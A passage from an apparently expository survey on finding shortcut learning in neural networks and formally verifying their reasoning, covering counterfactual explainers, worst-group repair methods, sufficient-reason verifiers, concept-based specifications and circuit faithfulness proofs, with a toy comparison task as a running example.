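The first group of networks has the best score in the table as long as the watermark is predictive. When it no longer is, their AUROC falls by 13 points, while the second group's hardly changes. The attribution maps had barely differed between the two groups.

Removing the watermark lowers the first group's AUROC less than spreading it evenly does, probably because AUROC depends only on how the pictures rank. If no picture has a watermark, they all lose the same push towards "dog", and their order changes little. If half of each class has one, watermarked cats move ahead of unmarked dogs. A test for a shortcut should therefore vary the feature independently of the right answer, because deleting it can hide much of the effect.

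In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues darkened half the animal pictures and brightened half the vehicle pictures in the training data. The AUROC of the resulting networks fell from 96.8 to 64.3 when lightness no longer indicated the class. A heatmap over the picture would be little help in finding this shortcut, because the change in lightness affects every pixel.

Another approach is to delete what the network should be using and see whether the task is still possible. *All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) did this with five collections of clinical speech recordings, training one classifier on full recordings and another on only the parts without speech. On TORGO, where the task is to recognise a speech disorder called dysarthria, the classifier trained on the silent parts scored 0.90 and the one trained on full recordings scored 0.87, where 1 is perfect. Silence cannot contain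 slurred speech, so the classifier trained on it must have used something else, such as background noise or microphone settings.

The TORGO result did not extend to the two Parkinson's disease collections, where the same sound features gave clearly lower scores on silence than on full recordings (0.46 against 0.74, and 0.65 against 0.75). TORGO also has only 15 speakers, so a test on a fifth of them covers about three people. The method can show that the data contain a shortcut, but not whether a network trained on full recordings uses it. Finding that out requires changing the background noise and running that network again.

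### Letting a program choose the change

These experiments worked because someone already suspected that the watermark, the lightness or the silence mattered. A counterfactual explainer is a program that looks for such features automatically, by searching for a small, realistic change to an input that flips the network's answer. Without the realism requirement, the search would usually return faint noise that means nothing to a person, so these programs use an image generator to keep the edited picture close to real ones. A person then judges whether the edited picture belongs to the class the network now assigns it.

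Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, illustrate this with a classifier of smiling faces, trained on pictures in which smiling people usually had a bolder watermark. One edit flipped the answer to "smiling" by changing the mouth into a smile, which they call a true counterfactual. Another flipped it by making the watermark bolder and leaving the face the same. This is a false counterfactual, and it shows that the classifier uses the watermark as a shortcut. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, give an example in which the training data for hair colour contain few blond men. When the program tries to turn a blond woman into someone the network classifies as "not blond", it sometimes produces a blond man.

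Edits can also reveal problems that a heatmap cannot show. Bender and colleagues list sensitivity to an object's size or position, sensitivity to the colour profile, and reliance on something being absent.

But a search for changes that flip the answer finds only features the network responds to. At (3, 2), the smallest change that flips Network B's answer lowers x1 to 2. The new answer, "x1 is not larger", is correct at (2, 2), so this is a true counterfactual and doesn't reveal B's flaw. Network A's smallest change moves both numbers to 2.5. Someone who compared many edits might notice that B's never involve x2. A more direct test is to change the input so that the right answer changes, then check whether the network's answer changes too. Raising x2 from 2 to 4 makes "x1 is not larger" the right answer, but B still answers "x1 is larger".

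### Accuracy in the worst group

Once testers have identified a shortcut, they can measure how much harm it does. They group the labelled inputs by class and by whether the shortcut is present, then compute the accuracy in each group. The lowest is the worst-group accuracy. Suppose every picture in a test set has either a bold or a faint watermark. The watermark is bold in 490 of the 500 pictures of smiling people and faint in 490 of the 500 pictures of people who aren't smiling. A network that detects smiles only by the watermark is right on 98% of the pictures, but its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

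Delzer and Bender used this measure to compare five ways of repairing a network that has learned a shortcut. They worked with nine data sets, eight of them made from 1,000 images each, in which the smallest groups had only eight training images. The methods were:

- DFR, which retrains the last layer on a small set with equal groups.
- Group DRO, which continues training with more weight on the groups where the network does badly.
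- P-ClArC, which finds the direction in a layer's activations that goes with the shortcut and removes it.
- RR-ClArC, which retrains the network with a penalty for responding to that direction.
- CFKD, which generates counterfactuals, adds the false ones to the training data with their correct labels, and retrains.

The table gives the worst-group test accuracy, in percent, for six of the nine data sets. All the methods except CFKD received the true group of each image.

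| Task | Shortcut | No repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | background brightness | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 37.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
| Smiling | boldness of watermark | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
| Blond hair | gender | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
| Cancer in tissue, version 1 | hospital's colour cast | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
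| Cancer in tissue, version 2 | hospital's colour cast | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 65.3 | 54.9 | 36.2 |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | size of follicle | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Most repairs helped, but no method was reliably best, and some lowered accuracy on the worst-performing group. CFKD had the highest average accuracy over the groups on six of the nine data sets. However, Bender is one of its inventors, and a second network trained on balanced data judged its counterfactuals in place of a human expert. A team with such data could deploy the second network instead. The comparison therefore shows how well CFKD can work with a very good judge, and a human judge might do better or worse.

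In practice, the groups may be unknown, so Delzer and Bender also tested a tool for finding them. SpRAy, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced with the horse example, computes an attribution map for every image and clusters similar maps, in the hope that each cluster represents one way of reaching an answer. It produced usable labels for only five of the nine data sets. In one of those five, only 6 of the 30 unsmiling faces it marked as having a bold watermark had one. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand, already knowing what they were looking for. SpRAy also uncovered two shortcuts that nobody had planned, a black bar across some tissue images and the background colour of some portraits.

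Small groups also make it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Delzer and Bender chose between settings using validation sets that had only two images in each of the smallest groups. By the formula for a test without failures, a network that classifies both images correctly has a 95% upper bound of 78% on its error rate in that group. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 images without an error. Collecting 59 examples of a rare combination may be expensive, but without them a good worst-group score is weak evidence that the repair worked. The score also covers only the groups that someone has defined, so a network that does well on groups defined by watermarks may still rely on the black bar.

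### Proving that some features are enough

A verifier can cover every possible change to a chosen set of features. A set S of features is a sufficient reason for the network's answer at x if holding those features fixed guarantees the answer, however the others vary within the allowed range. Formally, with e as the largest change allowed:

for every x′ with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for i in S, and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ e for all other i: argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x)

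If S is empty, this statement is the definition of local robustness. If S contains every feature, the statement is trivially true, so the useful reasons are small. A reason is minimal if removing any single feature from it makes the statement false.

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, compute minimal reasons by freeing one feature at a time:

1. Start with every feature fixed at its value in x.
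2. Free the next feature, along with those already freed, and ask the verifier whether the answer can now change.
3. If the verifier returns UNSAT, leave the feature free. If it returns a counterexample, fix the feature again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every feature has had its turn.

The features still fixed at the end are the reason. One pass is enough, because if freeing a feature allowed the answer to change early on, it would still do so later, when more features are free. Each feature in the reason also comes with a counterexample, which shows how the answer could change if that feature were freed.

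Suppose Networks A and B receive the input (3, 4), and any freed input can take any value from 0 to 5. Network A scores −1, which correctly indicates that x1 is not larger than x2. With x1 free and x2 fixed at 4, the verifier can return (5, 4), where A scores 1, so x1 has to stay fixed. With x2 free and x1 fixed at 3, it can return (3, 0), where A scores 3, so x2 has to stay fixed too. The reason for A's decision therefore contains both inputs.

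Network B scores 1 at the same point and wrongly answers that x1 is larger. Freeing x1 lets the answer change, for example at (0, 4). With x1 fixed at 3, B scores 1 whatever x2 is, so the verifier returns UNSAT and B's reason is "x1 = 3" alone. This proves that x2 has no effect on B's answer when x1 is 3, although a correct comparison of the two numbers would depend on x2. To prove that B ignores x2 everywhere, the user can join two copies of B that share x1 but receive different values of x2, as in the relational checks, and ask the verifier whether their answers can differ.

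A short reason does not always indicate a fault. At (3, 5), Network A's only minimal reason is "x2 = 5". No x1 in the range exceeds 5, so x2 = 5 settles the comparison whatever the value of x1. A person would give the same reason. Whether a reason can acceptably omit a feature depends on the task, and the verifier has no information about the task.

### How the order and the range affect the reason

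The same answer can have several minimal reasons. At (3, 2), Network A scores 1. Suppose each freed input may move by up to 0.6. Freeing x1 alone lowers the score to 0.4 at worst, so x1 can stay free, but x2 must then stay fixed, which makes x2 the reason. If the user frees x2 first, the reason is x1 instead. An auditor who found only one of these reasons might conclude that A depends on only one input.

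The reason depends just as much on the range. With a range of 0.4, A is locally robust at (3, 2), so the reason is empty. With a range of 1.2, freeing either input alone can change the answer, so the reason contains both. For one handwritten "0", Wu and colleagues found that every pixel could be free when the allowed change was 1% of the brightness scale. They suggest drawing how the reason grows as the range widens.

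VeriX starts with the pixels whose change affects the network's confidence least, since these are the most likely to stay free. For handwritten digits, with changes of up to 5%, this order gave reasons averaging 181 of the 784 pixels, compared with 294 for a random order. Each reason took about three minutes to compute. A later version, in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), improves the order using bounds on the network's output. It also saves time by freeing many pixels at once and splitting the batch only if the verifier finds a problem.

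Methods that rely on sampling are faster but often wrong. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) checked two of them, Anchors and SIS, on 100 images from each of three collections. At best, 25% of the sets they produced were sufficient, and for small colour photographs the figures were 3% and 0%. Samples rarely include the unusual combinations of pixels that change the network's answer. Many of those combinations would never occur in a real picture, so a set that fails verification might still be adequate for ordinary images.

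### The sizes that proofs have reached

One pass over a digit image needs up to 784 queries, each of which can take exponentially long. Bassan and colleagues reduce the time by merging units that behave alike into a smaller network, whose output is a range that always contains the original network's output. If a set of features fixes the answer in the smaller network, it also does so in the original. If the set doesn't fix the answer in the smaller network, the cause may only be the looser range, so the program splits some of the merged units and retries. This gives the same minimal reasons as the plain method in 36–56% less time. The method is still slow on traffic signs, where the average time per image fell from about six and a half hours to under three.

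De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) report in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* that earlier work could find minimal reasons only for networks with up to 20 to 60 ReLUs. Their program, FaVeX, starts each search for a counterexample from the input that came closest to being one in the previous search, and changes only the newly freed pixel. On a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs, it still took about four hours per image to compute ordinary sufficient reasons, which averaged 452 pixels, and it found no counterexamples. Every pixel in those reasons was included only because the verifier ran out of time, so the true reasons could be far smaller.

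De Palma and colleagues therefore propose a second definition of a reason, which lists undecided pixels separately and leaves them free while the program tests the others. Using it, FaVeX took about 74 minutes per image on the same network and returned 457 pixels on average, of which 207 had a counterexample and 249 were undecided. If those 457 stay fixed, changing the remaining 327 within the allowed range provably cannot change the answer. The counterexamples for the 207 also change undecided pixels, which might have been enough to change the answer on their own, so it is less certain that the answer depends on the 207. These averages come from only three images.

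### Reasons that a person cannot read

A list of 457 pixels, more than half the image, is a valid reason for a decision but doesn't explain it well. Even a short list can be hard to interpret. For a handwritten "2", VeriX returned parts of the digit and scattered pixels from the black background. Wu and colleagues interpret the background pixels as places where white would suggest a different digit, such as a "0" or a "3". This interpretation is plausible, but it is not part of the proof. A list of pixels also cannot establish that the network recognises a curve or a loop.

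Proofs about pixels are more useful when the auditor already suspects a particular area. To check a watermark, the auditor can run a single query that frees all the pixels in the watermarked corner and fixes the rest, without computing a minimal reason. UNSAT means that nothing placed in that corner can change the answer for this picture. A counterexample is an edited picture, which the auditor can inspect to see whether the change covers only the watermark or part of the animal too. This query is also much easier to solve than one that frees the whole image. To extend the result to similar pictures, the auditor could run the query on a sample of them and bound the share that fail.

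This works only if the shortcut stays within known pixels. A colour cast, the size of a follicle or the gender of a face is spread over the whole picture, and freeing every pixel that might carry it would also free the evidence for the right answer. A query that tests whether the network depends on gender but not on hair colour has to refer to those concepts directly, which requires a reliable way of reading them from the image.

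## Writing specifications in human concepts

A verification query that tests whether a network depends on gender but not on hair colour needs concept maps that measure both. Interpretability research, which studies how trained networks represent information and compute their answers, supplies such maps. With them, a query can refer to a bend in the road or the wheels of a truck, but the resulting proof is only as reliable as the maps.

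### Reading a condition from internal neurons

Consider a network that looks at a camera image and suggests where a car should steer. It should never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends strongly to the right. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* describes how to check such a rule and applies the method to a network developed by Audi:

1. People label images according to whether the road bends strongly to the right.
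2. A small second network, the characterizer, learns to predict these labels from the neurons in one of the main network's last layers.
3. The engineer records the range of values that each neuron in that layer takes on the training images.
4. A verifier searches these ranges for values at which the characterizer outputs "bends right" and the main network's remaining layers output "far left".

The verifier does not need to analyse the layers before the chosen one, because the proof covers every combination of values within the ranges, however an image produces them. A new image may produce a value outside these ranges, so the car needs a monitor that checks them while the network runs. The guarantee holds as long as the monitor raises no warning.

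Separate ranges for each neuron also include combinations of values that no image produces, and these often prevented a proof. Recording the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons excludes some of these combinations. Using images from one stretch of German motorway, the verifier proved the rule about steering far left but could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight on when the road bends right. The researchers suspect the network itself is the main reason.

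A late layer contains too little information to detect some conditions. A characterizer for traffic in the neighbouring lanes did hardly better than chance, probably because the network had discarded details that it didn't need for steering. An earlier layer might retain them, but the verifier would then have more layers to analyse.

The characterizer can also miss a bend, and the proof doesn't cover the images where it does. *Towards Safety Verification* therefore weakens the guarantee to a probability of 1 − γ, where γ is the chance that an image shows a bend and the characterizer misses it. A small γ can be misleading when bends are rare. If 2% of images show a strong right bend and the characterizer misses a tenth of them, γ is only 0.2%, but the proof leaves out 10% of the images with bends. The miss rate among images with bends is more informative, and a held-out test on such images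 can bound it.

### Using other networks inside the formula

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, allow complete networks to serve as conditions in a logical formula. They call these specification networks. If g is a network trained only to detect stop signs and f controls a car, the requirement to brake becomes:

for every x: if g(x) = "stop sign", then f(x) = "decelerate"

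The verifier analyses both networks together and searches for an image on which g detects a sign and f does not brake. Nobody has to define a stop sign in pixels, but g replaces the ground truth. If both networks miss the same signs, the proof still succeeds. In the comparison task, Network B always agrees with Network C, which computes 1.1·(x1 − 2), so with C as the reference, the verifier would prove B correct. With Network A as the reference, it could return (3, 5), where B is wrong. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture, and suggest that regulators could publish reference networks.

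A specification network can also describe which inputs are realistic. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, and it usually does so badly on inputs unlike its training data. Xie and colleagues add the condition that the autoencoder reproduces x to within a small error. Counterexamples for a digit classifier, which had looked like random noise, looked much more like digits under this condition. However, the autoencoder has the same gaps as its training data. If x2 was always 2 in that data, the autoencoder could learn to output 2 in place of x2, and the condition would then exclude nearly every input on which B makes a serious mistake.

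The experiments used small classifiers of digits and traffic signs, with at most three hidden layers of 35 neurons. For digits, every query that finished returned a counterexample. For traffic signs, the verifier proved that each classifier gives the right class whenever a detector trained for that class accepts the image. Xie and colleagues think the traffic sign result is due to the low resolution of 16 by 16 pixels. It is still surprising, because it covers every image, including noise, and nobody trained the networks to agree. A detector that rejects everything would satisfy the formula trivially, so it would be worth using the verifier to check that each detector accepts at least one image.

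### Comparing concepts in a truck classifier

Training a separate detector for every concept takes a lot of labelled data. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) instead uses CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. CLIP converts images and text into vectors of 512 numbers, and an image's vector points in a similar direction to its caption's vector. The direction for "wheels" is the average of the vectors of many captions that mention wheels. The strength of the concept in an image is the cosine of the angle between this direction and the image's vector.

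Their specification language, Con-spec, has a strength predicate that compares two concepts. The statement "wheels > ears" means that wheels are more strongly present than ears. This makes it possible to write:

if the network predicts "truck", then wheels > ears

Mangal and colleagues check whether the concept "wheels" is stronger than the concept "ears" whenever the network predicts "truck". They treat this as a test of whether the network makes that prediction for the right reasons. A counterexample is a state in which the network predicts "truck" although "ears" is at least as strong as "wheels".

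Checking this directly would require analysing CLIP's image network as well as the classifier. To avoid that, they split the classifier into an encoder, which turns the image into an internal state w, and a head, which turns w into class scores. They then fit an affine map, a matrix M and a vector d, so that Mw + d is as close as possible to CLIP's vector for the same image. The verifier has to find a w in a chosen region that satisfies two conditions:

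- The score for "truck" is at least as high as that of every other class.
- cos(Mw + d, ears) > cos(Mw + d, wheels)

Both cosines are divided by the length of Mw + d, so it cancels and the second condition becomes linear in w. The first condition is also linear, because the head of this classifier is a single linear layer. Each query is therefore a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Each took at most a few seconds.

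The classifier was a ResNet18 with 96.7% accuracy on RIVAL10, a set of 26,000 photographs in ten classes, including trucks, cars and cats. People had marked which of 18 attributes each photograph showed. Mangal and colleagues counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Pairing each class's relevant attributes with its irrelevant ones gave 522 comparisons, 72 of them for trucks.

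To validate the concept map, they measured how often the test images in each class satisfied the comparisons for that class. For trucks, the rates were consistently high except in comparisons involving "text". The affine map accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors. For verification, they kept only comparisons that held on more than 95% of the training images.

The verifier then checked these comparisons over three types of region. Where a comparison failed, it computed the most by which the irrelevant concept could exceed the relevant one.

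| Region of internal states | Result for trucks and cars |
|---|---|
| Range of each number in w over all images that the network assigns to the class | the largest violations |
| The same, using only images that it classifies correctly | smaller violations for every specification |
| 10 or 11 smaller boxes per class, each built from images that activate neurons in a similar way | the smallest violations overall, with different specifications holding in different boxes |

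The specification "rectangular > patterned" came closest to holding over the two larger truck regions, while "wheels > coloured eyes" had a high violation. Every specification held in three of the small boxes, but each of these boxes contained only one internal state. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, much like local robustness. They also tested CLIP itself as a classifier and found a counterexample to every specification, even when each number stayed within a quarter of a standard deviation of its class average.

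These failures do not show that the classifier recognises trucks by their eyes, because a box lets all 512 numbers take extreme values at once, and many such combinations probably match no photograph. Mangal and colleagues attribute many of the violations to this kind of noise.

Other researchers avoid the problem by checking concepts only on the inputs that arrive. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) compute the same comparisons for each new image and test whether the results look more like those of correctly or incorrectly classified images. This detected misclassifications and adversarial images with about 80% accuracy. *GAVEL* (2026) reads concepts such as making a threat or acquiring payment information from a language model's internal states, and monitors the model with logical rules about them. In *Runtime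 Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) monitor robots with statistically calibrated rules about sequences of events. Such monitors can stop a bad action but cannot show before deployment that none will occur.

### Activation patterns as specifications

The small boxes in the truck experiment came from patterns of active neurons. A ReLU is active if its input is positive, and images of the same class tend to activate many of the same ReLUs. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) use such patterns as specifications. For each digit, they list the neurons active on at least 99% of its training images and those inactive on at least 99%. The verifier then checks whether the network can classify any input that matches the whole pattern as a different digit.

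For the digit 1, the verifier proved that no input matching the strict activation pattern, anywhere in the input space, can be classified as another digit. This pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. Geng and colleagues report that neighbourhoods around the training images cover none of the test images, because two images of the same digit differ by much more than the usual robustness radius. A looser pattern, listing only neurons that behave the same way on every training image of a 1, covers 99% of the test images but allows counterexamples. The strict pattern also makes the proof easier, because the verifier need not split on the neurons that the pattern fixes.

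But the proof does not establish whether the network's answer is correct. Suppose Network B contains a neuron h = ReLU(x1 − 2) and answers "x1 is larger" whenever h is active. A verifier can prove that B gives this answer for every input that activates h, and h is active on every training example in which x1 is larger. B still wrongly gives this answer at (3, 5), where x2 is larger. Among the digits, 24 of the 10,000 test images followed the pattern of a digit other than their label.

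*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that learns such rules for a single layer with a decision tree. One rule for the digit 5 uses 12 conditions on the last layer. On test images, it was always right and covered 78% of the cases. If the tool fails to prove a rule over the full region, it tries smaller regions and eventually a single input, where the proof is bound to succeed. Users of a "proved" rule therefore need to check which region the proof covers.

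### Features from sparse autoencoders

A pattern of neurons has no obvious meaning to a person. Sparse autoencoders might provide features that are easier to interpret. They rewrite a network's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and researchers then try to match each feature to a concept. In the simplest design, each feature's activation is a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, so adding a feature to a verification query would take only one extra unit. The layers that follow would still be hard to verify in a large language model.

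So far, guarantees involving these features are mostly statistical. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replace a language model's internal state with the autoencoder's reconstruction and use the result to bound the original model's average loss. Their certificate can show that the features preserve enough information for prediction, but not that a feature labelled "threat" detects threats.

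Testing the labels requires annotated data. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) match features in vision models to human-annotated concepts, and allow several features to represent one concept. Of the measures they tested, only this matching and a score called TAPAScore reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. A high score on the other measures is therefore weak evidence that a feature is suitable for a specification.

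### Errors in the concept map

The main objection to all these methods is that an error in the concept map becomes an error in the guarantee. Suppose the internal state in the comparison task is the pair (x1, x2), and the specification is "if the network answers 'x1 is larger', then the reading for x1 exceeds the reading for x2". With accurate readings, Network A satisfies this everywhere and Network B fails at (3, 5).

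Now suppose someone trained the concept map for x2 on data where x2 was always 2, and it outputs 2 for every input. The map makes no errors on its training data. B now passes everywhere in the input space, because it answers "x1 is larger" exactly when x1 exceeds 2. A fails at (1.5, 1), where it correctly answers that x1 is larger but the concept maps output 1.5 and 2.

Statistical validation would catch this error if the test data included other values of x2. Mangal and colleagues' validation checks only whether images of a class satisfy the comparisons expected for that class. A map that measured "looks like a vehicle" under the name "wheels", and "looks like an animal" under the name "ears", could do very well. "If truck, then wheels > ears" would then mean little more than "if truck, then vehicle". A better test would compare trucks with visible wheels to trucks with hidden wheels, and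 RIVAL10's annotations of individual images should make that possible.

Validation measures the map's accuracy on ordinary images, but a verifier searches for the most extreme state in a region, where the map may be least accurate. Errors there can produce a false counterexample, or hide a real one and lead to a false proof.

Even an accurate reading of the internal state may not match the image. In one of Mangal and colleagues' examples, the ResNet18 classified a plane as a ship. CLIP classified the photograph correctly, but when given the ResNet18's internal state through the affine map, it also output "ship". The mistake had already happened in the encoder, so a check that starts from the internal state could find that "ship" fits the concepts perfectly. Hu and colleagues used this kind of comparison to locate errors in a ResNet18 trained on the same data, and attributed about 40% of misclassifications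 to the encoder. A characterizer in a steering network has the same weakness, because it cannot detect a bend that the earlier layers have missed.

### Whether the decision uses the concept

A concept can also be present in the internal state without affecting the answer. B's head gives x2 a weight of zero, yet with accurate readings B passes the specification above if the region comes from the training data. In that data x2 is always 2, so x1 exceeds x2 whenever B answers "x1 is larger". If a concept is absent from a layer, it is safer to infer that later layers do not use it, since they cannot use information that the layer no longer contains.

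Researchers test whether the decision uses a concept by changing the concept's strength in the internal state and rerunning the remaining layers. In the comparison task, this is equivalent to the earlier test of raising x2, which changes A's answer but not B's. Setting x2 to zero would be less useful because it changes neither answer at (3, 2).

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, do this with sets of concepts. They translate an image's internal state into CLIP's space, erase some concepts, translate it back and run the head. They then look for two kinds of minimal set:

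- sets that preserve the answer when the program keeps them and erases all other concepts
- sets that change the answer when the program erases them and keeps all others

For some correctly classified photographs, keeping only the concept "harbour" was enough for the networks to answer "ship", and keeping only "forest" was enough for "deer". Both concepts describe the background, so these networks may be relying on shortcuts.

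Fully checking whether a set of concepts is sufficient would require trying every combination of the other concepts, and the vocabularies had 150 to 300 concepts. Canizales and colleagues reduce this to a single run by assuming that restoring an erased concept never changes the original answer to a different one. Their experiments support the assumption, but it can fail. Suppose a positive score means "truck", two concepts each add 2 and a third subtracts 3. The full score is 1, so the answer is "truck". Keeping only the first concept gives 2, which is still "truck", but restoring the third gives −1, so the answer changes. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, 2026) also computes minimal sets of concepts and proves that they guarantee the classifier's prediction.

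Erasing a concept can also have side effects. One of the three erasure methods first rebuilds the internal state from a small number of concepts. For two VGG19 classifiers, this step alone often changed the answer, so Canizales and colleagues did not use the method on them. Anyone running such an experiment should first check that rebuilding the state does not change the answer.

For a linear head like the one in the truck classifier, it is easier to specify how the network uses a concept, because moving the internal state one unit in a fixed direction always changes the difference between two class scores by the same amount. A specification could require that strengthening "wheels" raises the score for "truck" relative to "cat", as well as requiring wheels > ears. In the comparison task, a similar rule would require the score to fall as x2 rises, which A satisfies and B does not.

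These interventions still depend on the concept map to choose which direction to change. If the "wheels" direction represents vehicles in general, changing it shows only that the answer depends on whether the image looks like a vehicle. Covering the wheels in real photographs would test the concept without using the map, but only on the photographs that someone edits.

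## Checking which internal components produce a behaviour

Researchers can work without a concept map by using the network's own components, such as its neurons. They replace the values that some components compute and check whether the output changes accordingly. This is the basic experiment of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the branch of interpretability research that relates a network's internal mechanisms to its behaviour. Researchers usually then claim that a certain circuit, or subset of components, produces the behaviour. A circuit is faithful if it matches what the whole network computes, and not only on a few examples.

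### Replacing values inside a network

Suppose Networks A and B each have two hidden units, h1 = x1 and h2 = x2. A's score is h1 − h2. B's score is h1 − 2, so B stores x2 but gives it a weight of zero. Both score 1 on the input (3, 2). If we rerun both on (3, 2) but replace h2 with 5, its value on the input (1, 5), A's score becomes 3 − 5 = −2 and its answer changes, while B still scores 1. The swap shows that only A's answer depends on h2.

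Researchers call this patching, or an interchange intervention. The input that supplies the new value is called the donor. Some experiments use zero or an average value instead, which can change the result. Suppose B stores its constant 2 in a third unit. Setting that unit to zero raises B's score at (1, 4) from −1 to 1 and flips its answer, so B depends on the unit. Swapping in a donor's value changes nothing, because the unit is 2 on every input and so carries no information about the input.

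Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found the same pattern in a small language model that answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effect also held for reworded questions. By the usual standards, these results suggest that the selected neurons are part of the mechanism for recalling capitals. But replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the values hardly varied between questions.

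In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions that take two steps. To reach the answer "Scar", for instance, a model must first work out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba. When Yavuz replaced the values of 12 neurons with those from a run on the question about the main character, the model answered "Simba". Across three models, this kind of swap made the intermediate answer score higher than the right one in 28 of 32 cases, while swapping random neurons never did. But values from unrelated questions typically removed 85–92% of the right answer's lead, so much of the effect may come from disturbing the neurons, whatever the new values represent.

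### Why outputs cannot settle a claim about mechanism

Researchers need such experiments because two networks can compute the same function in different ways, as a fourth network for the comparison task illustrates:

- Network D computes ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1).

At most one of the two terms is above zero, and the result always equals x1 − x2. D therefore gives the same score as A on every input, so no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish them, but patching can. With (3, 2) as the input and (1, 5) as the donor, replacing the second hidden unit gives −2 in A, as before. In D, the second unit is ReLU(x2 − x1), which is 4 on the donor, so the score becomes 1 − 4 = −3.

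He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, construct a similar pair from noisy units. One network has four units that feed back into one another, and the other is a simple chain. After a fixed delay, both produce each output with the same probability for every input, so their outputs at that delay cannot distinguish them, however many trials are run. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 on which network is which after about 17 trials.

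### Proving that a circuit matches the network

Most circuit experiments try a limited number of inputs and replacement values. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan use a verifier to cover whole ranges of them. They prove two properties:

- **Input robustness:** the components outside the circuit stay at fixed values, such as zero. For every input in a region around some sample inputs, the circuit's output must be within a tolerance δ of the whole network's output.
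- **Patching robustness:** the input is one of the samples, and the components outside the circuit take the values they would have on some other input. For every such donor in a region, the circuit's output must again be within δ of the network's.

To check either property, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network, as in the relational checks. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input. For patching robustness, the original network receives the donor input, and its internal values replace those of the components outside the circuit in the other half.

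The search works like VeriX's search for minimal reasons. It removes one component at a time and keeps a removal only if the verifier proves that the smaller circuit still has the property. The ordinary method tests the smaller circuit only on the sample inputs. The table compares the two methods for input robustness, with three sample inputs for each circuit. "Robust" is the share of circuits from the ordinary method that had the property over the whole region.

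| Task | Components in the network | Size from samples | Robust | Size with proof | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

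(The paper counts 31 neurons in the digit network, but its layers have 13, 11 and 10.)

All the proved circuits are robust, because the search accepts only robust ones. They need only a few more components than the sampled circuits, so their main drawback is that they take longer to find. Each sampled circuit took less than a second.

The robustness figures are low partly because of how Hadad and colleagues measured whether a circuit matched the network. For digits, the circuit's score for the correct class had to stay within 2 of the network's score. Meeting this rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for the circuit to give the right answer. They also tried a rule based more directly on the answer, which required the correct class's score to stay ahead of the runner-up's by at least half the network's original margin. Under this rule, 73% of the sampled circuits were robust.

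The regions are also small. For digits, each pixel could change by 1% of the brightness scale. At 5%, none of the sampled circuits were robust, and the proved circuits grew to an average of 29 of the 34 neurons. Requiring patching robustness can also lead to large circuits. For the small photographs, the proved circuits contained about 66 of the 72 filters. A circuit that large is faithful, but it does little to show where the computation happens.

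### Four grades of minimality

Smaller circuits are easier to interpret, so researchers look for minimal ones. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal", using a network built from XOR, an operation that outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network takes two bits, x1 and x2, and has six components:

- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2
- v6 = x2 XOR x2, which is always 0

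The output is the XOR of all six values. Equal values cancel, so v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and the network outputs x2. In this example, a circuit is faithful if it outputs x2 for all four inputs when the components outside it are set to 0.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | at least one component is essential, so that removing it breaks the match | all six components |
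| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks the match | {v1, v2, v3} |
| Subset-minimal | removing any component or group of components breaks the match | {v2, v4} |
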